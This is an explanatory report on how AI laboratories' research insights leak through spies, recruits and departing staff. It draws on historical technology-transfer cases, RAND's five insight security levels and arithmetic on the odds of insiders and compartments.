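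A job offer from a foreign royal is as consistent with ordinary recruitment as with espionage. The complaint does not accuse Alfozan of spying, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), and Judge Alex Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". On November 24 he allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

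The public record doesn't show why anyone planted the recorder, whether it captured anything valuable or whether anyone else received a recording. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, but that statement doesn't cover what people said in the room. If Dean is right about how little information amounts to a serious theft, a short recording of the right conversation could qualify.

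### More people to catch spies

These two cases are too few to estimate how often states infiltrate laboratories. Prosecutors bring only cases they can prove in public, and a successful insider may never be discovered. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Lohn had told the commission in April that many AI companies were relatively young and had little experience with sophisticated espionage.

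AI companies are now hiring counterintelligence staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Jason Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 9 people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI's total rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

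Some of that growth comes from the companies themselves getting larger. Anthropic's counterintelligence hiring rose about 2.4-fold between 2025 and mid-November 2026, while Zeki's estimate implies that its research and engineering staff grows about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's counterintelligence hiring also rose 2.4-fold, faster than its research staff, which roughly doubles each year. Job titles don't show how many of these people look for insiders and how many protect executives or track hackers.

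Infiltrators can enter an AI lab by applying for jobs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock-market listing, said people with false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. Anthropic also warned that governments and competitors might put pressure on staff after they joined. Screening applicants would not catch someone who was honest when hired and came under pressure later.

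Such an approach may look like ordinary socializing. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that it can begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. According to Ma, the warning signs O'Neill described include a relationship that develops unusually fast and repeated questions about sensitive work. Friendly engineers also ask each other about work, so these signs will produce many false alarms.

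### Rules about who may know and travel

Governments can also restrict people's access to technology before any theft happens. Under American export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". If a company would need a licence to send the technology to China, it also needs one to show it to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in California. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt, so the company no longer needs a licence once the engineer receives a green card.

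The rules do not cover published information or most basic research. They have traditionally restricted know-how for making advanced chips much more than methods for training language models. Extending them to algorithmic insights would require officials to decide which insights count, a choice RAND left to each company. A company would also have to keep some researchers out of discussions about their own experiments while it waited for a licence.

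Visa limits act earlier, by keeping people out of the country. In 2020 the first Trump administration barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it said supported China's military. Researchers at Lohn's Georgetown centre estimated that the order could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start graduate programmes in science and engineering each year. In September 2025 the second Trump administration added a $100,000 fee to many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The New York Times reports that China has meanwhile introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants.

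A student who never enters the United States can't learn an American company's secrets there, but the company also loses whatever that student would have contributed, and a Chinese laboratory may gain it. Simon (2026) argues in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that America's main advantage has been its ability to attract researchers from everywhere and use their skills well, and that recent policies have narrowed this advantage. Simon wrote the brief for the Quincy Institute, which generally favours a less confrontational foreign policy.

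China also restricts the movement of its AI talent. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These limits help China keep its know-how, but they could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning if they fear they won't be able to leave again.

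The restrictions probably affect tacit knowledge most. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at a Singapore research school, says famous researchers and founders may still find ways to travel, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs move less. Papers and code will still cross borders, but "What stops moving is the tacit layer". Li presents this as a loss, but for a laboratory trying to protect its lead, it is also the purpose of the policy, at least when the knowledge would have flowed out.

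### Does suspicion drive researchers to the rival?

If scientists feel the government treats them as potential spies, some may leave and take what they know with them. The main evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated purpose was to counter economic espionage and trade-secret theft, but many cases against academics were about undisclosed Chinese funding. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases in 2021 and found that only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Almost 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and several prominent cases collapsed.

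Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, tracked changes of affiliation in scientific papers and found a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists leaving the United States. According to a Stanford summary of the work, departures rose 75% after the initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 American academics of Chinese origin in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

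The study doesn't show that the initiative caused the whole rise. Chinese universities were improving and raising pay, the pandemic made travel difficult, and departures had been increasing before 2018. People who felt threatened may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Many more people think about leaving than leave. In the AI sample, which covers most of the initiative's duration, Sheehan and Zhuang found no unusual exodus.

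The United States may lose more from people who never come. Sheehan and Zhuang describe Chinese students who waited months for visas and engineers who had their devices searched at the border, and they see signs that more talented researchers are choosing to stay in China. Damien Ma of Carnegie China describes both a push away from the United States and a pull towards China's "formidable" AI industry, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). The two are hard to separate, because Chinese companies would be more attractive than a decade ago even if American officials had been entirely welcoming.

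Security officials reply that the threat is real whatever people think of the response. In early 2022 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology, and opened a new one about every 12 hours. Matthew Olsen, who ended the China Initiative as head of the Justice Department's national security division, said genuine security concerns had driven its cases. He dropped the name and the separate programme because they had created a damaging impression of bias, but he promised to keep prosecuting espionage. Wray's figures are better evidence of how seriously the FBI took the problem than of its size, because an open investigation may not lead to a proven theft.

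Officials also point to China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires citizens and organizations to assist state intelligence work. In their view, the state can threaten the family or property of even someone who is entirely loyal to their employer. This argument is stronger than one based on loyalty, but it applies to anyone with something to lose in a country that uses such pressure. It also doesn't cover insiders who can be recruited without a family connection. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who had worked at Twitter, of acting as a Saudi agent after he took money and a luxury watch.

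A numerical example shows why broad suspicion is a poor way to find insiders. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who were born in a rival country, and two of them secretly work for its government. A policy that treats all 1,000 as suspects will be wrong about 998. If it also raises their annual rate of moving to China by 75%, from the 1.7% in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample to 3%, about 13 more people a year will take their knowledge there lawfully. A policy that stops both spies might still reduce total leakage if they were passing on far more than those 13 remember, but the company would lose 13 colleagues' work as well. (Apart from the 1.7% and the 75%, these numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that the 75% applies to AI companies.)

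Lohn, who takes Chinese theft seriously, recommended more visas, more foreign students and a climate that makes researchers want to stay. Companies can still investigate suspicious conduct under these policies. Ding had an undisclosed role at another company and uploaded confidential files to a personal account, which would have been good reasons to investigate an employee from any country.

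## How much one person can carry and what the recipient must add

A spy or a new recruit can pass on an idea in a few minutes, but the recipient may need years to turn it into something that works. The recipient has to fill in details that person forgot or never knew. It also needs skilled staff, suitable equipment and time for trial and error.

AI companies don't publish accounts of how long they took to use a rival's secret. Older technologies are better documented, because historians, courts and reporters have had time to find out what knowledge people took with them and what the recipients lacked.

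### Laser builders who could not learn from papers

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed British physicists trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had made it work in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. The device was small and cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

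In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Much was soon published about the laser, but he met nobody who had built one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. In four of the 12 transfers of know-how he traced, someone had moved for a long period.

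Some physicists left out details on purpose. One told Collins, "I've always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But the laser's makers often didn't know which details mattered. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to cut them very precisely, which it couldn't do. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly by hand, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked. Collins thought better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this part alone.

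Physicists twice tried to learn how to build the laser from somebody who had "all the particulars" but had never built one, and failed both times. If AI is similar, a manager who has read every document about a large training run would be less useful to a rival than an engineer who kept it running.

Collins warned that this laser was an unusually good example of his argument, because the technology was so new that few physicists had picked up the relevant skills as students. His study also shows that capable rivals can miss an idea that would take one sentence to explain. A British laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians on the complicated version of the laser, but the simpler design had apparently not occurred to them. Such simple ideas are the easiest for one person to pass on.

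### Samuel Slater and Britain's emigration bans

Britain spent more than a century trying to keep its industrial know-how at home. A law of 1719 banned craftsmen from emigrating to rival countries and penalized anyone who tried to entice them. According to an excerpt from a history published by Grove Atlantic, bribing a skilled worker to leave was the best way to steal an innovation because reliable textbooks and journals hardly existed. Later laws banned the export of textile machinery.

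Samuel Slater got around these laws by memorizing a cotton mill. He had worked in English mills since he was 14 and supervised the construction of a new one. In 1789, aged 21, he sailed for New York disguised as a farmer. According to American Heritage's *Father Of Our Factory System*, customs agents searched passengers thoroughly, so he took only one document, his apprenticeship contract, and hid it.

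Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already had a spinning frame. City Journal reports that the two Scotsmen who directed its construction had seen the English system but had never run a mill, and that the frame worked poorly. Like the go-betweens in the laser study, they knew what the machine looked like but lacked the experience to make it work.

Slater rejected most of Brown's equipment and started again in January 1790. He had to make many of the tools himself and work out every measurement. The machines' parts ran at different speeds, and he had to remember the ratios because the tables existed only in England. A wheelwright cut the wooden parts, a local ironworker forged the metal ones, and Brown's relatives provided the money.

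At the first trial, the cotton piled up in the carding machine, which was supposed to comb the fibres straight. After several sleepless nights, Slater decided that the machine's teeth were too far apart and bent under pressure. The craftsman had never made teeth of that kind before. They beat the teeth into shape with a piece of grindstone, and in December the mill produced its first yarn, 11 months after Slater arrived. Someone with only drawings might have blamed the design and changed the wrong thing.

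The know-how then spread through Slater's own staff. By the end of the War of 1812, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Connecticut had 165 mills, and his former employees had started many of them. To prevent this, Slater had insisted on a bond that barred his first mechanic from disclosing or copying the work.

Britain's bans worked better against machines than against people. According to American Heritage, British agents and the Royal Navy intercepted almost all the machinery that Americans tried to smuggle out, but they could not search Slater's memory. Routledge's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* describes how France kept recruiting key British workers despite the 1719 law. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the effort, to show that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament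 let artisans emigrate from 1824 and lifted the ban on machinery exports in 1843.

The bans may still have delayed Americans. The first mill of this type opened in England in 1771, and Americans took 19 years to get a working copy, even though people in at least five states had tried to make cotton textiles. But very cheap British cloth also gave Americans little reason to invest in mills, so the bans probably account for only part of the delay.

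### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb shows what a state can do with stolen know-how when it will spend almost anything. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts.

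In a 1995 article, later a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined what happened next. The Soviet design team received Fuchs's documents in the second half of 1945 and decided that copying the American bomb would be safer than using its own design. It tested the copy in August 1949. Copying the bomb took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it.

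The team had to create a plutonium industry, cast large blocks of explosive without flaws and make all the charges go off at almost the same time. When its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people for the design centre, he had to explain why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not greatly reduced the experimental work.

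American physicists had misjudged the job in the same way. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

Estimates of how much time Fuchs saved the Soviets agree fairly well. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report from November 1950. The Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov said all the spies together saved one or two years at most, in an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years.

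An American official had reasons to emphasize the damage and a Soviet scientist had reasons to play it down, so their agreement makes the range more believable. If the Soviet project took four years with Fuchs's help, it would have taken four and a half to six years without it, so his information cut the time by a ninth to a third.

Much of the saving came from avoiding mistakes. According to History Today, Soviet scientists readily admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing dead ends. A researcher who tells a new employer which experiments failed helps in the same way.

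Some of what Fuchs knew was useless. When he left Los Alamos in 1946, its physicists favoured a hydrogen-bomb design that later proved unworkable. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) recounts that Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division, rejected the idea that Fuchs had given the Soviets useful hydrogen-bomb secrets. A rival that copies an AI laboratory's current plans can likewise get a method that the laboratory is about to abandon.

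### Why Britain took longer

Britain had much better access to people than the Soviet Union did, yet it took five years to build its bomb. More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, some of them wrote a manual from memory, which they hoped would spare Britain most of the original work. Fuchs was especially helpful, because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of the laboratory's work.

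The British could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but they lacked some practical knowledge. None of them knew how to make a crucible that would not react with molten plutonium. They never found a way to cast the explosives in precisely the right shape, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The first plan for an atomic research centre assumed fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

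The British weapons team also had trouble getting skilled staff released from other parts of government, whereas Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* attributes Soviet speed to outstanding pre-war research in nuclear physics and a planned economy that could concentrate people, materials and money on the bomb. Britain's experience suggests that former insiders can't make up for a shortage of resources.

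The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nuclear weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people can't fully write down. American designers told them that a newcomer took about five years to become useful. One had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and given up. They acknowledge that some designers may have stressed the importance of their own judgement because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests, although colleagues who favoured a ban did not dispute its importance.

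A more serious problem is that every country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb, so the total time doesn't show how hard the design was to copy. The case of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, avoids this problem because its staff could use the national stockpile and read everything Los Alamos had written. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, both failed, and the first left the tower that held the bomb standing.

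In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal, Michael Dennis attributes those failures partly to missing tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately tried a different design, so the failures are little evidence of how hard it is to copy one. Pakistan is a better example of copying. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a proven bomb design, and Pakistan still took several years to master implosion. Dennis argues that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a weapons programme, but makes it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail in its early stages.

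### Two recent cases from the chip industry

In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the alleged transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese company. They said a former Samsung researcher had copied about 600 manufacturing steps by hand to avoid detection. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (roughly $1.1 billion) over five years developing the technology.

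If each step took 100 characters to write down (an invented figure), the notes would come to 60 kilobytes. Few people could memorize that much, but it fits easily in a notebook. Prosecutors said that CXMT also hired other former Samsung staff and adapted the process to its own equipment. The charges were allegations. CXMT was founded in 2016 and was mass-producing memory chips by 2019, but it began mass-producing the more advanced type at issue in the case only in 2023. Part of those seven years went on building factories and learning to make simpler chips.

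China's attempt to build its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, relies more on people's experience. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed an EUV prototype in Shenzhen earlier that year. It could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip.

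The team had obtained parts from older ASML machines on the second-hand market. It mainly lacked optics as precise as those that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. ASML built its own first prototype in 2001, and manufacturers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. If the 2030 estimate is right, China will have gone from a prototype to chips in about five years instead of 18. That speed would be due partly to former ASML staff and partly to knowing that such a machine can work.

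| Case | What people carried | What the recipient still needed | Time to a working result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British TEA lasers | Published papers, then visits, calls and staff exchanges | Unwritten details and practice | Varied, with about six months lost on one part |
| Slater's mill | A design in memory and seven years' experience | Tools, castings, craftsmen and money | 11 months |
| Soviet bomb | A detailed diagram and description | A plutonium industry and a large staff | 4 years |
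| British bomb | The memories of former Los Alamos staff | Plutonium, practical techniques and skilled workers | 5 years |
| CXMT's advanced memory chips | About 600 handwritten steps and former staff (alleged) | Factories and a process adapted to its own equipment | Up to 7 years |
| Chinese EUV machine | Engineers' experience and second-hand parts | Precision optics | Unfinished in December 2025 |

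In this small set of cases, copying time depended more on how much the recipient had to build than on how much information it received. Slater brought far less on paper than Fuchs did, but a few craftsmen in Rhode Island and Massachusetts could supply the parts he needed.

### What a leaked training method still needs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is worth little to a recipient without computing power, data and engineers. One person can easily carry the Chinchilla finding, but only a company that can afford a large training run gets much from it. The software that keeps thousands of chips working together on one model is harder to carry, because one person may understand how it is organized but probably knows only part of it well enough to rebuild.

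The best public test of copying in AI came after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek had published its method, so copying it meant learning from a paper, as it had for the laser builders. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in *TinyZero*. They used a small model and a number game, and spent about $30 on computing.

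Matching DeepSeek's results took more work. In *DAPO*, Qiying Yu and colleagues (2025), including researchers from ByteDance, applied the method to an openly available model with 32 billion weights. Their first attempt scored 30% on the AIME mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for a model of that size. They suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details.

One of their fixes shows how small such a detail can be. DeepSeek's method compares each answer with the rest of its group, so the model learns nothing from a problem if its answers are all correct or all wrong. Yu and colleagues discarded these problems and drew replacements until they had enough useful ones. Several other changes had already raised the score from 30% to 42%, and this one raised it to 50%.

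ByteDance's researchers published their results about two months after the R1 paper. This was much faster than any of the industrial cases, although ByteDance already had the chips, skilled researchers and a strong model. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether DeepSeek used the same fixes. If it did, one of its engineers could have explained them to a rival over lunch and saved the rival several weeks.

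### When a leak saves no time

The time a leak saves depends on what else the recipient is waiting for. Suppose a rival would need nine months to produce a finished model: four to find a method, two to make it work on its own systems and three for the final training run. If the idea leaks on the first day, the rival skips the search and finishes in five months.

If the rival also has to wait six months for enough chips to start the training run, the leak doesn't help it finish the model sooner. Without the leak, it spends those six months finding the method and making it work, and finishes the model after nine months in total. With the leak, it has the method working after two months but has to wait four more for the chips, so it finishes at the same time. Its researchers can spend those four months working on something else.

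This may be why estimates of Fuchs's contribution are fairly modest. A better bomb design could not speed up the Soviet programme while it was still waiting for plutonium. Limits on chips can likewise reduce the damage from leaked AI methods. But the same limits make a method that saves computing power more valuable to the recipient. In the example, if the leaked method let the rival train with the chips it already had, the model would be ready after five months instead of nine.

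### Could AI methods spread faster than older technologies?

The main reason to expect faster copying is that AI researchers mostly work with software. A recruit can suggest a change, test it in a small experiment and see the result the same day, without having to cast explosives or grind mirrors. The final product is also easy to copy once it works.

Tools can also take over work that once depended on personal skill. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Similarly, free software now handles much of the routine work of training an AI model, including tasks that a specialist once had to program by hand.

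Buying equipment doesn't entirely solve the problem, though. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought specialized furnaces, high-speed measuring equipment and computer programs for its nuclear programme. It also had large resources and many trained scientists, but it had not built a bomb by the time the war began.

Unlike earlier tools, coding agents (AI systems that write and test software) can try to work out missing details. Given a one-paragraph description of a method, an agent can write several versions, test them on a small model and keep the best. This replaces some of the phone calls and visits that the laser builders needed. It also makes short hints more valuable, because a carrier who remembers only the central idea may be able to leave much of the rest to the agents.

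Agents help least with problems that show up only in very large training runs, because a team can't afford to repeat those runs a hundred times. A recruit who has watched such a run fail is therefore still valuable. The recipient must also get the chips, since agents don't provide them.

The earlier leak model gives a rough estimate of how far the lead would shrink if rivals copied faster. The delay in the model should run until the rival can use an insight, which happens after the rival hears of it. If methods improve threefold a year and the largest training runs grow fivefold, each month of delay adds about 0.4 months to the lead. If agents cut the time a rival needs to implement a leaked method from three months to one, the lead would therefore shrink by about 0.8 months. If agents also sped up the improvement in methods to tenfold a year, the same two-month cut would shrink the lead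 by about 1.2 months.

Researchers can test how much time agents save. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) uses a public contest in which people found successive ways to train a small language model faster. AI agents were asked to reproduce each improvement, with hints that ranged from pseudocode to a short paper, and they struggled even when the hints were detailed. Models have improved greatly since, so that result is out of date, but the design is still useful because researchers can vary the hints to measure how much a recipient gains from each extra piece of information.

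A more informative test would use current agents and much larger models, and give some teams a former insider to question. It should also compare teams with many chips to teams with few. Without such a test, the two months Yu and colleagues took is one data point from a case where DeepSeek had already published most of the answer.

AI companies could use their own records to measure how quickly recruits from rival laboratories get familiar methods working. They are unlikely to publish the results, because a recruit's former employer could use them as evidence in a trade-secret lawsuit.

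## Compartments, vetting and secrecy inside laboratories

Researchers who leave a laboratory still remember its methods, but the laboratory can limit how many people learn each method, vet those people more carefully, and control where they discuss their work. These measures slow research, so a company that relies on a technical lead has to decide how much speed to give up for secrecy.

### RAND's five levels

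Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels (ISLs), each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last. Each level describes what a company would probably have to do to protect an insight from that class of attacker.

The framework draws on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, which ten experts attended in person and ten joined remotely on their own schedule. They rated how feasible each kind of attack was for each class of attacker, and how well each set of defences would work. The RAND team also interviewed eight experts at greater length and searched the literature on past thefts. It then adjusted the levels where the ratings suggested defences were too weak or needlessly strong.

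The final list has 44 attack routes in nine categories, including hacking, human sources, physical access and compromised suppliers. RAND's earlier framework for model weights covered 38 of them. Five of the six new routes involve what people see, overhear, remember or say. These routes matter little for stealing model weights, which take up several terabytes.

Most of the participants were security specialists, and RAND listed only one under AI research. The framework is therefore probably more reliable on how attackers get in than on how much a restriction would hinder research.

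| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main new demands on staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Ordinary computer security, with no compartments |
| ISL2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, security training, formal exit procedures |
| ISL3 | A criminal group with $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, background screening, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for AI research |
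| ISL4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency, with 100 people, a year and $10 million | Two people present for the most sensitive material, approval for foreign travel, disclosure of relationships, review of publications, searches on leaving secure areas |
| ISL5 | A top-priority state operation, with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | Government-style clearance, no remote work, tighter travel limits, possibly living on site |

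Each level includes everything below it. The first four describe a system that would "likely" stop the matching attacker, while ISL5 describes one that could only "plausibly be claimed" to do so.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI companies already meet ISL1 and ISL2. ISL3 roughly matches what defence contractors do. The top two levels would change a company's daily work and might require government help. Secure buildings and vetting programmes can take years to set up, so a company that starts only once it faces a determined state will probably be too late.

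The experts agreed on the basic measures, the need for compartments and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical protections such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. People from intelligence agencies mostly considered these essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. The experts also argued about measures that would hurt productivity. Both sides accepted that strong security works better and costs a lot, but they disagreed about whether a company's secrets were valuable enough to justify it.

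### How a compartment works

A compartment is a body of information that only named people may see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. A researcher on the team that chooses training data needs to know how the mix of data affects the recipe's efficiency.

Without any controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher saves it on her laptop. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs the exchange, but any employee can still open the recipe. At ISL2 she has to ask through her manager, and the training team's leader sends her a summary of how the results vary with the data instead of the recipe itself, which she doesn't need.

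The higher levels make this arrangement harder to get around. At ISL3 each compartment has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement, and software alerts security staff when two teams exchange material for the first time. At ISL4 two people must approve the summary, each team's files have separate encryption keys, and the researcher's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators pass on her request, and staff deliver the answer by hand on a storage device.

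Anyone who spies on the data team gets the full recipe in the first two cases and only the summary in the later ones. ISL2 therefore provides much of the benefit with fairly little burden, as long as managers follow the rules even when they are in a hurry.

Hidden marks can identify who leaked a document, but they can't trace a leak made in conversation. Another ISL4 measure could sometimes do so. The company gives each group a slightly different version of a recipe, for example with one setting changed, and watches for the versions to appear elsewhere. But it would have to see a rival's recipe to notice a match, and its own researchers might waste time on an altered setting.

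### The insider arithmetic

If each person with access has an independent probability p of being compromised, the chance that at least one of n people is compromised is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Dean starts by assuming that 0.5% of staff at American AI companies are compromised, meaning that they are actively leaking, either as spies or under coercion. That is roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. The table also shows rates of 1%, which Dean expected at the peak in 2026, and 0.05%.

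| People with access | p = 0.05% | p = 0.5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 200 | 10% | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 5% | 39% | 63% |
| 50 | 2% | 22% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |

Nobody outside the intelligence services has good evidence of the true rate at an AI company, and it may differ a lot between companies.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a foreign agency chooses its targets. If a company halves the number of people who know a secret, the agency can spend twice as much effort on each of them. Suppose this doubles each person's chance of being an insider from 0.5% to 1% as the circle shrinks from 200 people to 100. The chance of at least one insider is still 63%.

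Vetting is meant to lower p, the chance that any one person with access is an insider. If it cut p tenfold, a company could give 100 people access with only a 5% chance of including an insider. But no study shows that vetting achieves anything like this at AI companies. British security officials cleared Klaus Fuchs for secret work more than once while he was passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

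Monitoring can catch people whom vetting misses, but it also produces false alarms. Suppose 5 of 1,000 employees are insiders, and a system that looks for unusual behaviour detects 4 of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The system will produce about 24 alerts, of which about 20 are false. Investigators could check that many cases discreetly, but a company that suspended everyone flagged would mostly punish innocent people.

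Vetting was one of the recommended priorities in the survey by Gekker and colleagues, but leaders did not place it among the ten most important. RAND's workshop participants put much more weight on personnel. This may be partly because the survey covered AI security in general, including customers' systems and power grids as well as laboratory secrets.

Compartments reduce the damage an insider can do. Without them, a single insider could take all of a company's secrets. Suppose the company instead divides its secrets equally among five compartments, each with 200 of its 1,000 researchers. If each researcher has a 0.5% chance of being an insider (p = 0.5%), the company still has a 99% chance of having at least one, and each compartment has a 63% chance. But all the secrets are exposed only if all five compartments have one, and the chance of that is 0.63^5, or about 10%.

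### Where compartments break

Some people need access to every compartment. If 20 managers in the example have access to all five, the chance that insiders can get everything rises from 10% to about 19%. A foreign agency would most want to recruit these managers, so the real increase would probably be larger.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address this at ISL5 by barring people in the most sensitive compartments from working in any others. They acknowledge that this is particularly hard in AI research, which often requires combining insights from several areas. For instance, two techniques that each save 30% of computing power may save little more together than either does alone if both fix the same problem. Two researchers who each know only one of the techniques could spend weeks on a combination that a colleague who knew both would have rejected.

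The Manhattan Project had the same difficulty. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each scientist to know only what his own job required. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow a regular colloquium at Los Alamos, where scientists from different divisions discussed the whole problem. The colloquium probably helped them finish sooner, but Fuchs was one of the scientists with this broad access.

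Summaries can also leave out something important. In the imaginary company, the training team decides what the data researcher needs to know, but as Collins found with the laser builders, people who have made something work often can't tell which details matter. At ISL5, she can't ask the team follow-up questions in conversation.

Internal AI tools create a newer problem. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal a restricted method to an employee who is only asking about a bug. The company can limit the assistant to what its user may read, but this doesn't help if the assistant was trained on the company's own research, because the method may then be in the model's weights. From ISL2 onwards, RAND therefore recommends controlling the use of insights as training data. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, permission systems for AI agents ranked third in importance.

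According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search it. Prosecutors also say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting a recorder, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Those documents were not training secrets, but an employee could search for a training method in the same way.

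### What laboratories have done so far

Companies rarely describe their internal secrecy, so most of the evidence comes from interviews and anonymous employees. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that thousands of people across the leading laboratories could see the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or compartments. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview that Anthropic limited how many people knew about each efficiency gain, so that very few could leak them all.

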